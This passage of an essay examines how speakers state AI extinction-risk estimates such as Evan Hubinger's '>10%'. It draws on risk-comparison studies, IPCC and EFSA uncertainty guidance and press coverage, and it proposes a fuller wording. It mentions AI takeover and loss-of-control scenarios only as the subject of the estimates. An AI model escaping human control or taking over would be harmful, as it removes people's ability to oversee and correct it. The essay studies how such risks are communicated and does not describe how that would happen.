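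The manual explains that such a remark seems to imply that anyone who drives has no right to object to the fumes. It compares only the size of the risks, although people also care whether a danger is voluntary, familiar, controllable or potentially catastrophic. The plane comparison uses the same reasoning in reverse, since a listener who would refuse a 10% risk on a plane must apparently refuse it from AI. But the features it leaves out mostly make AI look worse than flying, because extinction by AI would be involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and as catastrophic as anything could be. Ignoring these features makes the factory's fumes sound better than they are, but in the case of AI it omits some of the best arguments for the warning. The plane comparison also leaves out AI's benefits, which count against the warning.

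The ranking was based mostly on experience and guesswork. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four groups to judge 14 sample statements from the manual. They found no correlation between people's judgements and the manual's predictions. Critics suggested the scenario had been too calm, so Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, repeated the study with more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a version with an angry town and an unknown manager. The predictions failed again, and more than half of all ratings were positive. In a later note on Covello and colleagues' manual, Sandman accepted that research had not supported all of the manual's conclusions, but stood by its advice on the worst comparisons.

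Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom co-wrote the manual, defended that advice with an experiment in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They noted that the sample comparison of unrelated risks came with a statement that it was meant only to give a sense of scale, and they suspected that comparisons claiming to show a risk is acceptable would do worse. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in a case about asbestos in a school, where the estimated risk was 0.23 deaths per million students.

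| What the jurors received | Average perceived risk, from 1 to 7 | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate alone | 3.53 | 54% |
| The estimate and a comparison with smoking, diet drinks, peanut butter and other risks | 2.48 | 30% |
| The same, followed by an expert's criticism | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison had a large effect, but one page of criticism removed that effect. The critical expert said that the asbestos figure might be inaccurate and that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one. These objections correspond to the plane comparison's two claims, about evidence and about acceptability, but the jurors heard both objections together, so the experiment can't show which one changed their minds. The study was small, and its comparison was meant to reassure people. None of these experiments tested a comparison meant to alarm them, though the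 result suggests that the plane comparison may persuade an audience only until someone answers it.

Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, asks speakers whether they are sure of the data on both risks, and whether they are trying to settle in advance what the audience should accept. The plane comparison fails the first test. Whether it fails the second depends on what the speaker says after asking the plane question. Harris and Raskin's audience could still have argued that AI is worth the risk if someone had told them what the benefits might be.

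### May a speaker use a number because it works?

Some people who warn about AI may privately think that a 10% chance of extinction is a poor measurement but a good way to get governments to act. Climate scientists have faced a similar temptation. The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open or honest. Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that, in John's view, honesty should be the default, but admitting uncertainty can paralyse governments because people mistake it for incompetence. A falsely precise figure might then "well-lead" the public, that is, lead them to a true belief that a careful statement would not.

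Even if John is right about climate science, his argument fits AI extinction poorly. He has in mind institutions such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which report conclusions that a field has reached by its own standards. AI researchers have reached no such conclusion about extinction. If nobody has established that the risk is about 10%, a speaker who makes the figure sound firmer than it is cannot know whether they are leading the audience towards the truth or away from it. John himself thinks scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which would presumably include choosing a number for its effect.

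Other philosophers reject the argument even for established science. Kelsall argues in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* that experts may not lie or conceal things to keep the public's trust. Figdor argues that people choose among many competing sources, so honesty matters most for institutions that can't take the public's deference for granted. AI companies are in that position because people already suspect them of exaggerating for profit, and one inflated figure would confirm the suspicion.

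Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They consider some of these important in themselves and others open to trade-offs. A speaker who sincerely believes the 10% figure and compares it with a plane crash is being honest, and the comparison is highly relevant to the audience, but it omits how anyone reached the figure and how far other estimates differ from it.

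Keeping quiet about the risk can mislead people as well. Keohane and colleagues discuss the IPCC's Fourth Assessment, whose projections of sea level rise were incomplete because scientists were too unsure how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might break up. Readers who took the published range as complete could have underestimated the danger. An AI company that listed only the risks it could measure would give its readers the same false impression.

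## How can an extinction estimate be stated so that it is not taken for a measured rate?

After the Fourth Assessment, the IPCC told its authors to distinguish how likely an outcome is from how well founded that judgement is. Most public statements about AI extinction give only a likelihood. Listeners then have to guess how good the evidence is, and a comparison with planes encourages them to overestimate it.

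### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) uses *likelihood* for the probability of an outcome, which may come from statistics, models or expert judgement. It uses *confidence* for how valid a finding is, based on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far experts agree (low, medium or high). Confidence has five grades, from "very low" to "very high", none of which is a probability. The two delivery drones that each had a 10% chance of failure would get the same likelihood, but their engineers would have much more confidence in the figure for the old model.

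People often confuse how likely a claim is with how strong the evidence for it is. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether that agency thought the claim less likely or had weaker evidence for it.

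Under the IPCC's rules (Mastrandrea et al.), authors should state the likelihood of an event only if they have high or very high confidence in it. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain why, without giving a likelihood or a confidence grade. AI extinction seems to belong in this category, so an IPCC author would probably not print "10%". But "limited evidence, low agreement" fits a risk of 10% as well as a risk of one in a million. Authors should also report unlikely outcomes with severe effects, with numbers where possible, and rate a cause separately from its consequences. For AI, that would mean judging whether anyone will build superintelligence separately from what it would do.

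The IPCC also translates likelihoods into words. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has adapted the IPCC's scale, but the two scales differ at the lower end.

| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | 1–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) or almost impossible (EFSA) | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Neither the IPCC's nor EFSA's probability scale suits extinction estimates. The IPCC's ranges for unlikely events all start at zero, so "unlikely" covers both 30% and one in a million. On EFSA's scale, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be "almost impossible", although a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

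Readers also misinterpret verbal probability terms. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2009 experiment in which David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. Participants who could consult the IPCC's table whenever they liked did worse than those who saw the numbers next to each term, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Later studies, including one with samples from 24 countries, gave the same result. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret a term differently when the consequences seem more serious, so they may not read "unlikely" the same way when it describes extinction as when it describes a wet summer.

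### "90% certain"

Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, advise EFSA's staff to write that experts are "90% certain" of something instead of giving it a "90% probability", so that readers don't mistake an expert judgement for a frequency. Staff should also name the event, place, period and any conditions, and make clear that 90% is not the share of experts who agree. If the experts can't give a probability, they should say so.

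The phrase "% certain" works less well for low probabilities. Being "10% certain" that AI will kill everyone sounds like doubting it, so Hart and colleagues would instead say that Hubinger is less than 90% certain that AI will not kill everyone by 2036, which states the more likely outcome. That wording is accurate, but it is hard to follow and makes the warning easy to miss. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving the chances of both dying and surviving, because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. However, when EFSA tried statements framed both ways in five focus groups, no group had a majority that preferred them. For a warning about extinction, it seems simplest to state the chance of extinction and say whose estimate it is.

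### Disputed numbers in an official report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Their section on loss of control gives no probability. It says that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention, and that some believe they could end in human extinction. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. These differences show policymakers what to investigate, but "likely enough to deserve attention" could mean 0.1% or 30%.

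Bengio and colleagues did print disputed forecasts on another subject, the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. Their report gives the AI experts' median of 20% and the superforecasters' 8%, and notes that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. A reader can see who gave each figure and on what assumption. The report could have presented extinction estimates the same way, since the results of the 2022 tournament were already public.

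### Four ways to state the risk

A single number, such as "more than 10%", is short and easy to compare with other numbers. It shows roughly how worried the speaker is, and a critic can check whether it fits the speaker's other beliefs. But it leaves out everything else, including whether it came from measurement.

A range of expert estimates shows how much experts disagree, but not why. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. That range only describes what half of one group answered and is not a margin of error. Hart and colleagues warn that people tend to focus on one end of a range, and suggest adding a central estimate, which here would be the median of 3%.

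Describing a risk only in words avoids false precision, but listeners have to guess how large the risk is. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, as humans are today, and he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. The word "high" conveys both that the risk is large and that it is too large, so it could be used by someone who thinks takeover is probable or by someone who puts the chance at 2% and considers that intolerable.

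Christiano went on to give rough figures, which are far more informative than "high". He said that the risk was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow it down. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he called the risk over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Taken literally, that means anything above 5.5%, the midpoint between the two, or above about 3% if he was thinking in ratios.

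Vague words for probability have misled people making serious decisions. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, US military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

The remaining option is to state the number with its basis, which takes much longer to say but lets the listener know what the number refers to and where it came from.

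### Rewriting "more than 10%"

Hubinger's sentence, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", already makes clear whose estimate it is and what period it covers. The table adds the missing parts one at a time, and its right-hand column, read from top to bottom, forms the complete statement.

| What it adds | Wording |
|---|---|
| Whose judgement | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally believes |
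| Event and date | that there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. |
| Conditions | He thinks today's models pose little risk and is worried about superintelligent AI, which might arise if AI systems improve themselves. **Not stated:** how likely he thinks such AI is, and what precautions his figure assumes. |
| Reasons | He says that Anthropic has not found a way to make such AI pursue what people intend. |
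| Spread | Informed people disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, half of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. |
| Past cases | No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so all of these figures are judgements and none is a measured rate. |
| What would change it | **Not stated:** what evidence would raise or lower his estimate. |

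Stating a fixed date prevents "the next decade" from turning into "by 2030". The remark that Anthropic lacks a solution comes from TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news brief. The remark gives a reason for worry, but it doesn't explain why the figure is 10% rather than 3%.

A summary of an extinction estimate should mark missing details rather than fill them in with plausible guesses. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarises the risk as applying "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's sentence. Marking the condition as missing would let an interviewer ask Hubinger about it.

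The same goes for evidence. A useful answer would name a result, a deadline and a new estimate, and listeners could then check the arithmetic. Suppose a speaker who puts extinction at 10% thinks that a planned test of control methods has an even chance of success, and that success would lower the estimate to 5%. Failure must then raise it to 15%, because the possible later estimates have to average out at today's:

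0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%

If the speaker says that failure would leave the estimate at 10%, the figures contradict each other. Either today's estimate should be lower or the test would be weaker evidence than the speaker thinks.

### A plane comparison about acceptability

A speaker who wants to argue only that the risk is unacceptable doesn't need Hubinger's number. The comparison could go like this:

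> Nobody can count AI extinctions the way investigators count plane crashes, so I can't give you a measured risk. But if a plane's designers had serious reasons to think it had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, we would ground it until they had shown it was safe. I think we should demand the same of any AI that might kill everyone. If you think its benefits justify a bigger risk, I'd like to know how big a risk you would accept.

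With about 100,000 commercial flights a day, a 1 in 1,000 risk of crashing would mean about 100 crashes a day, so the argument holds for a risk far below 10%. This wording also lets the speaker avoid comparing AI researchers to the engineers who built the plane, and acknowledge the benefits that the usual comparison omits. The speaker still makes one claim about evidence, that there are serious reasons to fear extinction, and has to be ready to give those reasons. If a listener answers that the risk is far below 1 in 1,000, or that AI is worth more risk than a flight, both people will know what they disagree about.

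### Length and retelling

The full statement in the table is nearly 150 words long, compared with ten for Hubinger's sentence. People will rarely repeat a statement that long, and some won't finish reading it. In EFSA's focus groups, participants generally found shorter statements easier to understand, and some members of the public found information about uncertainty overwhelming. Readers may also take a long list of qualifications as a retreat from the warning.

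Journalists have dropped or changed much shorter qualifications. Maxwell's headline leaves out "more than". Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns Christiano's loose comparison into an estimate, although the article quotes his words. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%. His coin-flip odds were for AI taking control if development continued at full speed.

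EFSA publishes in layers, with a short message for everyone and more detail for people who want it. Hart and colleagues say headlines must express the same degree of certainty as the assessment. The short version of Hubinger's estimate might be: "One Anthropic researcher believes AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, but nobody can measure this risk, and most experts asked in 2022 gave lower figures." A headline writer may still cut everything after the date, but is more likely to keep "One Anthropic researcher believes" because it contains the sentence's subject and verb. The full version belongs in parliamentary testimony or a company's risk report, where readers have time and may act on the figure.

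### How good is the evidence for this advice?

The advice to use numbers has the best support, from experiments by Budescu and by Mandel and Irwin. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra precision of numbers makes forecasts more accurate, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. Rounding the forecasts into broad categories, like the ranges that common probability words cover, made them less accurate. That is a good reason to prefer "30%" to "a fair chance" for an election or a missile test. But the researchers could score only questions whose answers became known, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 10% chance of extinction from a 5% chance.

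Experiments also support stating the chance of the outcome that matters to the decision, and they suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only slightly. EFSA's own studies are weaker evidence. The focus groups had 39 participants, the online survey drew more than 1,900 responses after EFSA and its partners promoted it, and both recorded mostly what people preferred or thought they understood. In one group, five of the seven members of the public preferred a statement with "about 80%", and none preferred a range. Hart and colleagues nevertheless advise against "about", because people disagree on how much leeway it allows.

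The rest of the advice is based mainly on reasoning. It includes naming the person who made the judgement, marking missing elements, mentioning the lack of past cases, asking what would change the estimate, and separating acceptability from evidence. Hart and colleagues found little research on how to communicate subjective probabilities, and acknowledge that they based some of their guidance on judgement. Researchers could test the rewritten statement by giving some people Hubinger's original sentence, others the short version and others the full one. Each person would retell it to someone else, who would say where the number came from. If the full version left these listeners no better informed than the short one, its extra words would serve no purpose in a news report.
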